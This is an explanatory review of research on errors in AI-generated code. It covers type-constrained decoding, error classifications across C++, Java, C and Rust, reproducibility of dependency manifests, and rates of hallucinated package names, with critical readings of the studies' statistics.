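Checking one drawn token at a time saves time because the first token drawn is usually acceptable, as it was in 99.4% of cases with Gemma 2 2B. Earlier systems checked the whole vocabulary at every step. When Mündler and colleagues tried that with their type checker, every task ran past the five-minute limit. Checking one token at a time raised their median running time by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

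### The experiment on TypeScript

If missing type checks cause most compilation errors, adding them should remove many errors, and a syntax check alone should remove few. Mündler and colleagues tested this on TypeScript versions of the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, using six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model wrote four programs for each of 159 HumanEval problems and one for each of 384 MBPP problems. For the syntax check, the researchers assumed a perfect system that would make every program with a syntax error compile, rather than running a real one.

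The table gives the number of programs that failed to compile when the models wrote them from a description.

| Model | HumanEval, no check | Syntax | Types | MBPP, no check | Syntax | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 67 | 64 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 | 30 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 | 32 | 32 | 19 |
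| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 80 | 71 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| All six | 292 | 259 | 94 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

Averaged over the models, with each counted equally, the perfect syntax check cut errors by 9.0% on HumanEval and 4.9% on MBPP, while the type check cut them by 75.3% and 52.1%. (The caption of the paper's results table gives the type check's cuts as 74.8% and 56.0%, but the table's rows average to 75.3% and 52.1%. Mündler and colleagues give only "more than half" in their abstract for the PLDI conference in June 2025, which fits both pairs.) Pooling all the programs gives cuts of 68% and 53% for the type check, because the weaker models made most of the errors and Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama gained less than average on HumanEval.

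Across all the tasks, an average of 94% of compilation errors were type-checking errors and 6% were syntax errors. The type-checking category includes undeclared names and functions that might end without returning a value, as well as type errors in the narrow sense. The result still fits the argument, because the models had learned the context-free part of TypeScript almost completely, and most of their errors depended on declarations elsewhere in the program.

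The share of programs that passed all tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, that meant a rise from 29.1% to 30.2%. The share could not have risen much, because only 540 of the 6,120 programs had originally failed to compile. For the stronger models, most of the programs that newly compiled also worked: 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. Translation from Python improved by 5.0%. The gain was 37.0% on repair, where every program starts out failing to compile.

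Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama 34B was about to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The constraint made it write `.toString` instead, and the model then repeated itself until it reached the output limit.

One design choice also favours the constrained method. The checker did not cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures. The number of errors therefore could not go up, and part of the drop might come from the second try.

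### A less favourable repeat

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same checker on the same six models, with ten runs per setting and three temperatures. They applied the constraints to every program, including those that would have compiled without them. Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in the other two the difference was not significant. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them. The share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%. Constraints helped CodeLlama and Gemma 2 2B write code that compiled, at least at higher temperatures, but did not help them solve more problems.

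Excluding runs that hit a limit, only 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid, but the checker also blocked valid code. It rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the real compiler accepted. Many programmers call a helper function before defining it further down the file, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. In one HumanEval problem, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. After `is`, the checker permitted only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in test for invalid numbers, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

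To separate the effect of such gaps from the effect of constraints in general, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration format whose grammar a checker can cover completely. With the full grammar, Gemma 2 2B matched the reference file exactly in 48.1% of cases, up from 31.3%. The much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already made hardly any syntax errors, stayed at 62.5%. When the researchers removed only the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 1.9%, and nearly all its runs ended at the time or token limit.

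A complete checker can help a weak model a good deal, but a slightly incomplete one can ruin a strong model's output. No complete checker exists for TypeScript. Extra training on programs that the checker accepts reduced the difference for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, but the model still scored lower with constraints (77.6%) than without them (82.0%).

Constraints also act too late for some errors. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, from the same group as the original method, describe a Rust function that takes a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message and then uses the reference, which Rust forbids. The simplest repair is to copy the text on the first line instead of referring to it. But the partial program can still be completed into a valid one until it uses the reference, two lines later, and by then the decoder can no longer change the first line. The constraint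 can only force the model into an unlikely continuation, without a message explaining why. No constrained decoder for Rust exists, and building one would require reproducing a part of the Rust compiler that has more than 600,000 lines of code.

Newer systems try to make constraints easier to write and to extend them beyond types. *ChopChop* (2026) lets users program the properties they want to enforce. *AGDecode* is for C, and one of its aims is to permit a division only where the program has established that the divisor is not zero. This would let the software prevent one kind of runtime error during generation.

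All these methods need the model's token probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models generally return only the finished tokens. Type-constrained decoding has therefore been tested mainly on small open models from 2023 and 2024. A company could run the checks on its own servers, as some already do to guarantee JSON output. Newer models still make type errors. In Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' tests of generative compilation, which sends compiler messages to the model while it is still writing, type mismatches were the most frequent error in Rust code from models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8.

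## Which errors occur, and how studies classify and count them

Nogueira and colleagues collected 86,726 generated programs that had failed and sorted them by cause. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed on at least one test. Seven models wrote the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust to solve 1,651 programming contest problems. The researchers describe the study as the largest of its kind, and it gives a good picture of which errors are common. Most of its results are percentages of errors, not of programs, so they are easy to misread.

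The problems, and the programs that six of the models wrote from a plain prompt, come from a benchmark that Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) introduced in *PROBE*. Each model attempted every problem five times in each language, at a temperature of 0.6. The plain prompt described the problem, the input format and the input size limits, and asked for a complete program that reads the input and prints the answer. For the error study, the researchers added a seventh model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and ran all seven again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

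### How the programs got their labels

A compiler's message shows where compilation failed, but not necessarily why. Nogueira and colleagues therefore classified errors by cause, with one list for compilation errors and another for runtime errors. They adapted both lists from *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which classified ChatGPT's failed answers to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They dropped the classes that make sense only on LeetCode, such as giving a function a different name from the one in the site's template, and added one class for missing imports and two for rules that only Rust has. They also removed the general class "syntax error", so a missing bracket is counted under "other" or in a similar class.

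Two experts then labelled 600 programs by hand, 75 for each language and kind of error. A program that fails to compile can have several labels, so the researchers measured agreement on these programs with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both experts chose divided by the number that at least one chose. It was about 0.8. Runtime errors have one label each, and for these the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.62. The experts often disagreed about why a program had crashed, and settled those cases by discussion.

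GPT-4.1-mini, one of the seven models whose errors were being classified, labelled the rest. On the 600 hand-labelled programs, its labels matched the experts' exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error. It made systematic mistakes on some C and C++ crashes. When a program in these languages accesses memory it may not use, the operating system often stops it and reports only "segmentation fault". GPT-4.1-mini tended to label such crashes as out-of-bounds access, meaning the use of a position outside an array.

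To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each count by the classifier's precision (the share of its labels that were right) and divided it by its recall (the share of true cases it found). For out-of-bounds access in C++, this lowers the count from 970 to about 780, still far more than any other class. They report that the correction did not change the overall trends. In Rust, however, the published precision and recall would lower out-of-bounds access from 1,603 to about 1,030 and raise bad input handling from 1,264 to about 1,770, so the two would swap ranks. The precision and recall for Rust come from only 42 hand-labelled examples, so the order of classes with similar counts is uncertain.

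### The common errors in each language

The first table lists the main compilation errors for the plain prompt, without step-by-step reasoning. The percentages are shares of all compilation labels in each language. Each language had 57,785 attempts, so the counts can be compared directly across languages.

| Compilation error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 3,795 (56.6%) | 292 (8.1%) | 2,432 (35.5%) | 2,656 (20.5%) |
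| Type mismatch | 1,358 (20.3%) | 1,551 (43.0%) | 1,497 (21.9%) | 5,616 (43.4%) |
| Undeclared variable | 410 (6.1%) | 566 (15.7%) | 713 (10.4%) | 490 (3.8%) |
| Undeclared function | 454 (6.8%) | 64 (1.8%) | 1,150 (16.8%) | 177 (1.4%) |
| Ownership or lifetime | 2 (0.0%) | 0 | 0 | 2,165 (16.7%) |
| All labels | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |

In one C++ program, GPT-4.1-mini used `uint32_t`, a type for 32-bit whole numbers, without including `<cstdint>`, the file that defines it. C and C++ programs need an include line even to print text. Java loads its basic classes automatically, and Rust does the same with its most common types, so a model has fewer lines to leave out. The C++ code had one missing import for every 15 attempts, and the Java code had one for every 200.

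In the study's example of a type mismatch, a Java program applies the remainder operator to an ordinary number and a `BigInteger`, a type for whole numbers of any size that the operator does not support. Type mismatches make up about 43% of errors in both Java and Rust, but for different reasons. Java has about as many type mismatches as C and C++, and its share is high only because it has so few missing imports. Rust has about four times as many type mismatches. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this is due to Rust's strict type system and the smaller amount of Rust in training data. For example, Rust does not allow a 32-bit number to be added to a 64-bit one until the programmer converts one of them, whereas the other three languages convert it automatically.

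Ownership errors occur only in Rust, apart from two that the classifier must have mislabeled. In Rust, each value has one owner at a time, and a program may not use a value after transferring ownership of it or keep a reference to a value that no longer exists. A C++ program that breaks these rules usually compiles, and may or may not crash when it runs.

The runtime errors differ even more between languages.

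| Runtime error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 970 (60.0%) | 1,845 (45.5%) | 1,510 (51.1%) | 1,603 (28.1%) |
| Numeric overflow | 62 (3.8%) | 220 (5.4%) | 145 (4.9%) | 2,508 (44.0%) |
| Bad input handling | 69 (4.3%) | 1,045 (25.8%) | 36 (1.2%) | 1,264 (22.2%) |
| Memory exhausted | 173 (10.7%) | 62 (1.5%) | 946 (32.0%) | 30 (0.5%) |
| Runaway recursion | 130 (8.0%) | 580 (14.3%) | 35 (1.2%) | 166 (2.9%) |
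| All labels | 1,616 | 4,051 | 2,955 | 5,700 |

Out-of-bounds access is the most common error in every language studied except Rust. In the study's Java example, a loop starts at `i = 1` and reads `dp[i-2]`, so it first tries to read `dp[-1]`, which does not exist. Java checks every array access and stops the program if the position is invalid. C and C++ normally don't check, so the program may read memory next to the array and keep running. C++ has the highest share of these errors but the lowest count. The count is probably low partly because some mistakes never caused a crash.

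The usual input functions in C and C++ skip spaces and empty lines, so a program written for the wrong input format often reads the wrong values and prints a wrong answer. Java and Rust parse input more strictly, so the same mistake raises an error. Runaway recursion, in which a function calls itself until the memory set aside for calls runs out, is most common in Java. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to Java's strict default limit on that memory.

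### Hidden numeric overflow

Models wrote Rust and C programs for the same problems, but the Rust programs had 2,508 numeric overflows and the C programs had 145. Most of this difference comes from when each language checks for overflow.

An ordinary 32-bit whole number can be at most 2,147,483,647, so if a program multiplies 50,000 by 50,000, the result of 2.5 billion doesn't fit. Python still gives the right answer because its whole numbers grow as needed. In Java, the value wraps around to −1,794,967,296 and the program continues. C and C++ programs usually do the same, although those languages leave the result undefined. A Rust program panics in a debug build, which programmers use during development. A release build, used for finished software, omits the check by default, so the value wraps around.

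In the study's example, a Rust program panics because it computes `d.pow(n)` (`d` to the power of `n`) without checking the size of the result. A C program doing the same integer calculation would continue with a wrong value. If the Rust programs had been compiled in release mode, most of their 2,508 overflows would also have led to wrong answers or other kinds of crash. Excluding the overflows, out-of-bounds access would make up 50% of Rust's runtime errors, almost the same share as in C.

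The Rust count doesn't apply directly to C, because Rust programs normally use unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, for array positions. Computing 0 − 1 with unsigned numbers is an overflow in Rust, while a C program using signed numbers gets −1 and may still work correctly. Some of the Rust overflows probably come from this difference. LeetCode offers a rough comparison because it runs C and C++ programs with extra checks. Liu and colleagues counted 194 runtime errors in ChatGPT's programs there, and integer overflow was the third-largest class, with 23.

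An overflow can also be classified as another kind of error. In one C++ example from *PROBE*, a program reserves space for N(N − 1)/2 entries, with N = 100,000. *PROBE* attributes the crash to a failed attempt to reserve 5 billion entries. But the program declares N as an ordinary 32-bit integer, so N(N − 1), which is almost 10 billion, would normally wrap around to about 1.41 billion. The program would then reserve about 705 million entries of one bit each, or 88 megabytes, which nearly any machine can provide. It probably crashed later, when it used an entry past the end. If so, the underlying cause was the overflow, which neither "memory exhausted" nor "out of bounds" describes.

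### Shares and rates

Error studies mostly publish each kind of error as a share of all errors. To find out how often a model forgets an import, a reader needs the rate, which is the number of those errors divided by the number of attempts. For C++ with the plain prompt, the rates are easy to calculate because each model made 8,255 attempts (five at each of 1,651 problems).

| Model | All labelled errors | Per 100 attempts | Missing imports, share | Missing imports per 100 attempts | Type mismatches, share | Type mismatches per 100 attempts |
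|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 30.1 | 53.5% | 16.1 | 22.9% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 11.8 | 55.9% | 6.6 | 23.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 6.9 | 93.2% | 6.4 | 2.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 4.2 | 57.1% | 2.4 | 14.1% | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 102 | 1.2 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 29.4% | 0.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash omitted imports about as often as Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and far less often than Qwen2.5 14B. Missing imports account for 93.2% of its compilation errors, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, because it made hardly any other compilation errors. Type mismatches make up a larger share of compilation errors for gpt-oss-120b than for any of the other models, but Qwen2.5 14B made 19 times as many of them.

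Training on code seems to lower the number of errors without changing the mix of error types much. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B has nearly the same share of each type as the general-purpose Qwen2.5 14B, but well under half as many errors.

### Difficulty and step-by-step prompting

*PROBE* sorts the problems into four difficulty levels by how long and complicated the human solutions are. The easiest level has 796 problems and the hardest has 74, so the raw counts for each level must also be divided by the number of attempts before they can be compared. Each problem had 140 attempts, because each of the seven models tried it five times in each of four languages.

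| | Level 0 (easiest) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing imports, share of compilation labels | 38.9% | 29.3% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Missing imports per 100 attempts | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Type mismatches, share of compilation labels | 29.4% | 34.6% | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| Type mismatches per 100 attempts | 2.0 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 |

As problems get harder, missing imports fall by a third as a share of errors, but their rate per attempt more than doubles. Nogueira and colleagues state at one point that errors such as missing imports and bad input handling "often decrease" with difficulty, but this is true only of their shares. Bad input handling falls from 25.8% to 10.9% of runtime errors, while its rate rises slightly, from 0.9 to 1.1 per 100 attempts. The researchers are right that difficulty doesn't raise all errors equally, since type mismatches grow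 faster than missing imports.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) shows the same effect with newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its 1.35 million test results cover problems with known fast solutions and NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Wrong answers make up 46.6% of failures in the first group and 33.2% in the second. But tests failed more often in the second group (60.9% against 37.6%), so wrong answers were more common there as a share of all tests (20.2% against 17.5%). The difference in runtime errors was larger, with 26.9% of all tests in the second group against 8.7% in the first.

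Step-by-step prompting lowered missing imports in C++ from 56.6% to 40.7% of compilation labels. The total number of labels also fell, from 6,706 to 5,909, so the number of missing imports dropped from 3,795 to about 2,400. The other classes all gained share. Undeclared variables rose from 6.1% to 6.8% of labels only because the total fell; their number stayed at about 400. But calls to undeclared functions increased in number, from 454 to about 740. A model that plans its solution in steps may divide the program into more functions and then leave some of them out, though the study does not test this.

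Code can also fail to compile because the model's reasoning gets mixed into it. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports that 31 of a Claude model's 115 failures with step-by-step prompting were compile errors, and links them to long reasoning that broke the format of the answer. GPT-4o had only six compile errors among 199 failures. A compile error caused by broken formatting is weak evidence of whether the model knows the programming language.

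### Why categories differ between studies

Earlier studies of generated Python used much smaller samples and also counted programs that ran but gave wrong answers. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi-Dakhel and colleagues (2024) examined 333 faulty Python programs from CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. They built their list of ten classes from the programs themselves, which took about 108 hours of work. The most common class was misinterpretation of the request, at 20.77% of programs, followed by a missing corner case, at 15.27%. For example, one Codex program was supposed to check whether an address belongs to the user's own computer, but it recognised only three of the possible names for it.

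Nogueira and colleagues' lists include neither class, because a program based on a misreading of the request usually compiles and runs. Tambon and colleagues' list also mixes causes of faults, such as "misinterpretation", with types of fault, such as "syntax error", and one program can have both.

Studies classify the same mistake differently. In one of Tambon and colleagues' examples, a program calls `find_path_to_glob`, a function that doesn't exist. They label this a "hallucinated object", while Nogueira and colleagues would label it an undeclared function. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-performance computing, would count it as a "type or declaration error", along with missing headers and type conflicts. *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (2023) puts all compilation and runtime errors in a single class.

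The studies' results seem to contradict each other. Syntax errors make up between 53% and 85% of compilation failures in *HPC-Bench*'s three experiments. Nogueira and colleagues have no syntax class, and their "other" class is at most 4% in each of the four languages. Part of the difference must be real, because *HPC-Bench* uses specialised code with its own notation and counts mistakes in that notation as syntax errors. In the TypeScript experiment by Mündler and colleagues, type-checking errors made up 94% of failures, but that class also included undeclared names.

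Some languages need their own error classes. *DatalogBench* (2026) tested models on Datalog, a logical query language whose programs consist of rules. Of 2,665 compilation failures, 54% came from helper relations that a model invented but did not define properly. Another 5% came from writing `not` where this version of Datalog requires an exclamation mark.

The Rust compiler gives each kind of error an official code, so studies can use the same names, but the shares they report still vary widely. Code E0308, for a value of the wrong type, accounts for about 38% of errors in Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' tests, both in translating C code and in using recently changed libraries. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), it accounts for 6.8%. The agents in that study were repairing existing projects, where many of the errors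 were unresolved imports and undeclared names. So the mix of errors depends on the task as well as on the model and the language.

Some failures are caused by the benchmark rather than the model. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal et al., 2026) sorted the compilation failures of three small models that were repairing security faults in C. About 64% to 65% had causes such as missing project files, or function headers that the dataset's makers had damaged. This figure was almost the same for all three models, although the largest has nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, which suggests that compile rates on such a benchmark mostly reflect the benchmark's flaws.

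Error counts also depend on when errors are counted. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the working records of a project written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 episodes of writing code, Claude introduced an error and corrected it before saving the change to the project's history. Four of the errors were in the program, and the other 11 were mistakes in tests or failures to update them. A study of only the saved history would have missed all 15. Garousi and colleagues concluded from their review that the evidence on generated code is fragmented and hard to combine, and one reason is that studies count errors at different points.

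### Old models, contest problems and newer evidence

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably produce secure and correct code without human oversight. Their data contradict their further claim that all models frequently make basic mistakes, such as missing imports. The newest model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, omitted one import across 8,255 C++ programs, and its 102 labelled errors affected at most 1.2% of those programs. They acknowledge that their study leaves out the most recent models.

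Compilation errors are also weak evidence that human oversight is needed, because a compiler finds them without human help. When the study had models retry, they removed most of these errors after seeing the error message. Mistakes that some languages don't report, such as overflows and missing array bounds checks, are stronger evidence, but the study can't count them in those languages.

The error study counts only compilation errors and crashes, so it excludes wrong answers and timeouts. According to *PROBE*, 68% of GPT-4.1-mini's C++ test runs passed, 25% gave wrong answers, 3% timed out, 3% failed to compile and 1% crashed. The study therefore covers about an eighth of this model's failures, but more than 70% of Qwen2.5 14B's failures in Rust. The better the model, the less these counts reveal about how often its code is wrong.

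Contest problems overrepresent some errors and exclude others. Their strict input formats probably cause more input errors than occur in ordinary programming, as the researchers acknowledge. Each answer is also a single file that doesn't depend on outside packages or the rest of a project, so the many everyday errors that involve those dependencies can't occur.

No study seems to have repeated this count with the same classes on the models of late 2026, and the available results for newer models come from other tasks. When these models work as agents, crashes make up a small share of their failures. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) examined 200 failures on data analysis tasks and attributed 6.5% of GPT-5.5's and 12.6% of Kimi K2.6's to crashes, timeouts or missing dependencies. Wrong analysis and failure to find the right data were far more common. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade software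 projects to a new version, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's 136 failures were implementation errors.

In less common languages, newer models still make many basic errors. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on Verus, an extension of Rust for code with mathematical proofs. When the models had to write a formal description of what a program should do, syntax errors made up 72.3% of GPT-5.5's errors and 48.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote control programs for industrial machines in Structured Text, a language that few people outside the field use. Across all methods, including some with repair, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% passed. For single answers, the share of programs that failed to compile rose from 9% on the shortest tasks to 27% on the longest. Compilation failures still fell from 71% to 53% of all failures,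 because the share of programs that compiled but behaved wrongly rose even faster.

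## Missing, undeclared and invented packages

Correct code can still fail on a machine that lacks a package it needs, as the averaging program does without `rich`. Programmers prevent this with a dependency manifest, a file that lists the outside packages a program needs. The file is usually `requirements.txt` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript and `pom.xml` in Java. A package manager reads the manifest and downloads the packages from a registry, a public collection that almost anyone can upload to. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes the manifest can leave out a package, specify conflicting versions, or list a package that does not exist.

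A clean-environment test checks whether the packages listed in a project's manifest are enough to run the program. Researchers start with a machine that has only an operating system and the language's basic tools, install the listed packages, and try to run the program. They reset the machine after each project because a leftover package could hide an omission in the next manifest. A program passes if it runs, even if its output is wrong.

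### Projects that run on a clean machine

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 prompts to three coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.1, Gemini with 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0 (not the 2021 model of the same name). The tasks included web scrapers, machine learning pipelines and database applications. Every prompt asked for a complete manifest and code that would run in a clean environment. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any fix.

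| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All three | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

Vangala and colleagues attribute the low Java figure to Java's manifests, which are nested XML files with complicated version rules, while a Python manifest is a plain list. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Code did as well in Java as in Python.

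Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, and completing those 10 manifests would have raised the success rate only to 71.7%. Another 50 failures came from bugs in the code or project files. For example, some agents had squeezed several files into one, which broke the references between them. Sixteen projects were too malformed to attempt, 15 had other problems such as version conflicts, and 4 clashed with the operating system. Fourteen of the 95 projects did start, but the strict rule counted them as failures because they needed an outside service such as a database.

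Some of the study's other figures contradict each other. It reports that projects need 13.5 times as many packages as they declare, but gives the ratio for Python alone as 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another. It also puts the share of projects with an undeclared package at both 13% and 4.3%. The counts for each agent add up to 13 projects out of 300, so 4.3% is correct.

The study has no human comparison group, and people's code often fails this kind of test too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites an analysis of a Harvard research archive in which only 25% of files in R, a language for statistics, ran at the first attempt. Those files were research scripts whose authors had not been asked for a complete manifest, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

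### Declared, installed and traced packages

A manifest does not have to name every package that a program uses, because the package manager automatically installs the dependencies of each listed package. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a Python manifest that lists only `pandas`, a package for data tables. The package manager also installs `numpy`, `python-dateutil`, `pytz`, `tzdata` and `six`.

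Vangala and Malik compare three sets of packages for each project. The declared set is the packages listed in the agent's first manifest. The installed set is what the package manager reports once the project works or the attempts run out. They find the traced set by recording every file the program opens during one run and working out which packages those files belong to.

Suppose the manifest lists `tabulate` as well as `pandas`, but the program never uses it. The differences between the sets then look like this:

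| Gap | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Declared but not loaded | `tabulate` |
| Hidden | Loaded but not declared | `numpy` |
| Bloat | Installed but not loaded | `tabulate`, and `tzdata` if the program uses no time zones |

A hidden package does not usually stop the program from running. The most common ones in the Python projects, `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, are installed with `pandas`. But a security check that reads only the manifest will miss them, and a later release of one could break the program if the manifest does not pin its version.

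The study covered 50 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each attempted every task once in each language, and Claude Code attempted them all twice more, for a total of 1,000 projects. In JavaScript, about 49% of declared packages were phantom, 62% of loaded packages were hidden, and 22% of installed packages were bloat. In Python and Java, only about 5% of declared packages were phantom. These figures come from a single run of each program, so a package needed only for some option looks unused. The C++ figures mean little, because the compiler builds many libraries into the program and they leave no trace when it runs.

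The agents rarely chose the same packages. Vangala and Malik measured agreement with the Jaccard index (shared packages as a fraction of all those listed). Agreement was lowest between Codex and Gemini in JavaScript, at 7.3%, and was below 50% for every pair of agents even in Python. Claude Code never produced the same list in all three attempts at a task, and the average agreement between its attempts ranged from 7% in JavaScript to 14% in Java.

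Two different package lists can both be correct because many packages do similar jobs, so low agreement between lists does not measure how often they are wrong. But because the lists differ so much, a security review of one generated project is little help in assessing the next one from the same prompt. Many of the packages were also unnecessary. Claude Code added outside packages about 92% of the time on tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone.

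### The effect of repair rounds

When a project failed, the researchers copied the error message into the conversation and let the agent revise its code and manifest, up to ten times. Claude Code's success rate on the first attempt was 96% in JavaScript, 86% in Python, 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. After repair, it was 100% in all four languages. Most repairs took one to three rounds. Only six of the 600 projects from the main comparison still failed after repair, three of them Codex's C++ projects.

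Error messages helped so much because they gave Claude Code information about the test machine that it could not get from the source code, as the C++ failures show. In 28 of its 32 failed first attempts, the project relied on a system library, such as OpenSSL for encryption, that many developers' computers have but the test machine did not. Claude Code had written its first manifests for a typical developer's machine, and it fixed all 28 once it saw the error.

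The first-attempt rates differ greatly from those in the 2025 study. Claude Code's rate fell from 80% to 18% in Java, and Gemini's from 100% to 32% in Python. The new prompt is a more likely explanation than such a large decline in the agents themselves. It asked for an exact version number for every package, including indirect ones, and one wrong number can stop the installation. Projects with longer manifests failed more often in Python, Java and C++, which fits this explanation, but Vangala and Malik classify the causes of failure only for C++.

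The paper's abstract also states that newer agents show "no meaningful improvement". The paper does not compare older and newer agents or give exact model versions, so this claim has no visible support.

### Packages that do not exist

A package hallucination is a reference in generated code to a package that does not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these hallucinations, covering 16 models and 576,000 generated samples of Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 19.7% were not in either language's package registry. The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

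These models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer ones and collected 199,840 answers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers included such a mention.

The two ranges have different denominators, package mentions in one and generations in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 39,969 generations but only about 30,000 package mentions, because many answers used no outside package. Of those mentions, 1,098 (3.63%) were of invented packages, and they occurred in about 935 generations (2.34%). The share of mentions measures how likely a package name from the model is to be invented, while the share of generations measures how often a user will get an answer that contains an invented name.

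Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. A refusal can't contain an invented package but still counts as a generation, so frequent refusals lower the share of generations with invented packages and make a model look more reliable. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing only by the number of answers that weren't refusals.

| Model | Share of mentions | Share of generations | Refusals | Share of generations without refusals |
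|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of mentions and the lowest share of generations, but it ranks in the middle on generations when refusals are excluded. The corrected figures are still not perfectly comparable, because the prompts a model refuses may be harder or easier than the rest.

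Churilov concludes that the 2026 models match the best commercial models of 2024, and that the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer lags behind. The comparison over time is only approximate. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, which produced about four names per sample. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, which gave fewer than one per answer for Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented packages. The result for one large open model is also weak evidence about the small ones that people run on their own computers.

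### What the live registry checks corrected

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They compared each name with package lists from 2025, so packages uploaded after the lists were made looked invented. For the November version, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly and counted a name as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also checked the creation dates of packages that did exist, and still counted a package as invented if it was uploaded after the model named it.

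The largest correction involved Python import names, which can differ from the names that the package manager needs. A program that uses the image library OpenCV contains `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. The earlier versions counted many such import statements as hallucinations although the code was correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, another 51 were packages that already existed, and most of the rest were names that no registry would accept.

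Churilov also counted the names that all five models had invented. The published figure fell from 127 to 104, of which 88 are Python names and 16 are JavaScript. The earlier figure should have been 139, according to the stored data. Just over half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character. Models from four companies probably make the same mistakes because they learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which use a package's informal name.

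### Invented names that attackers register

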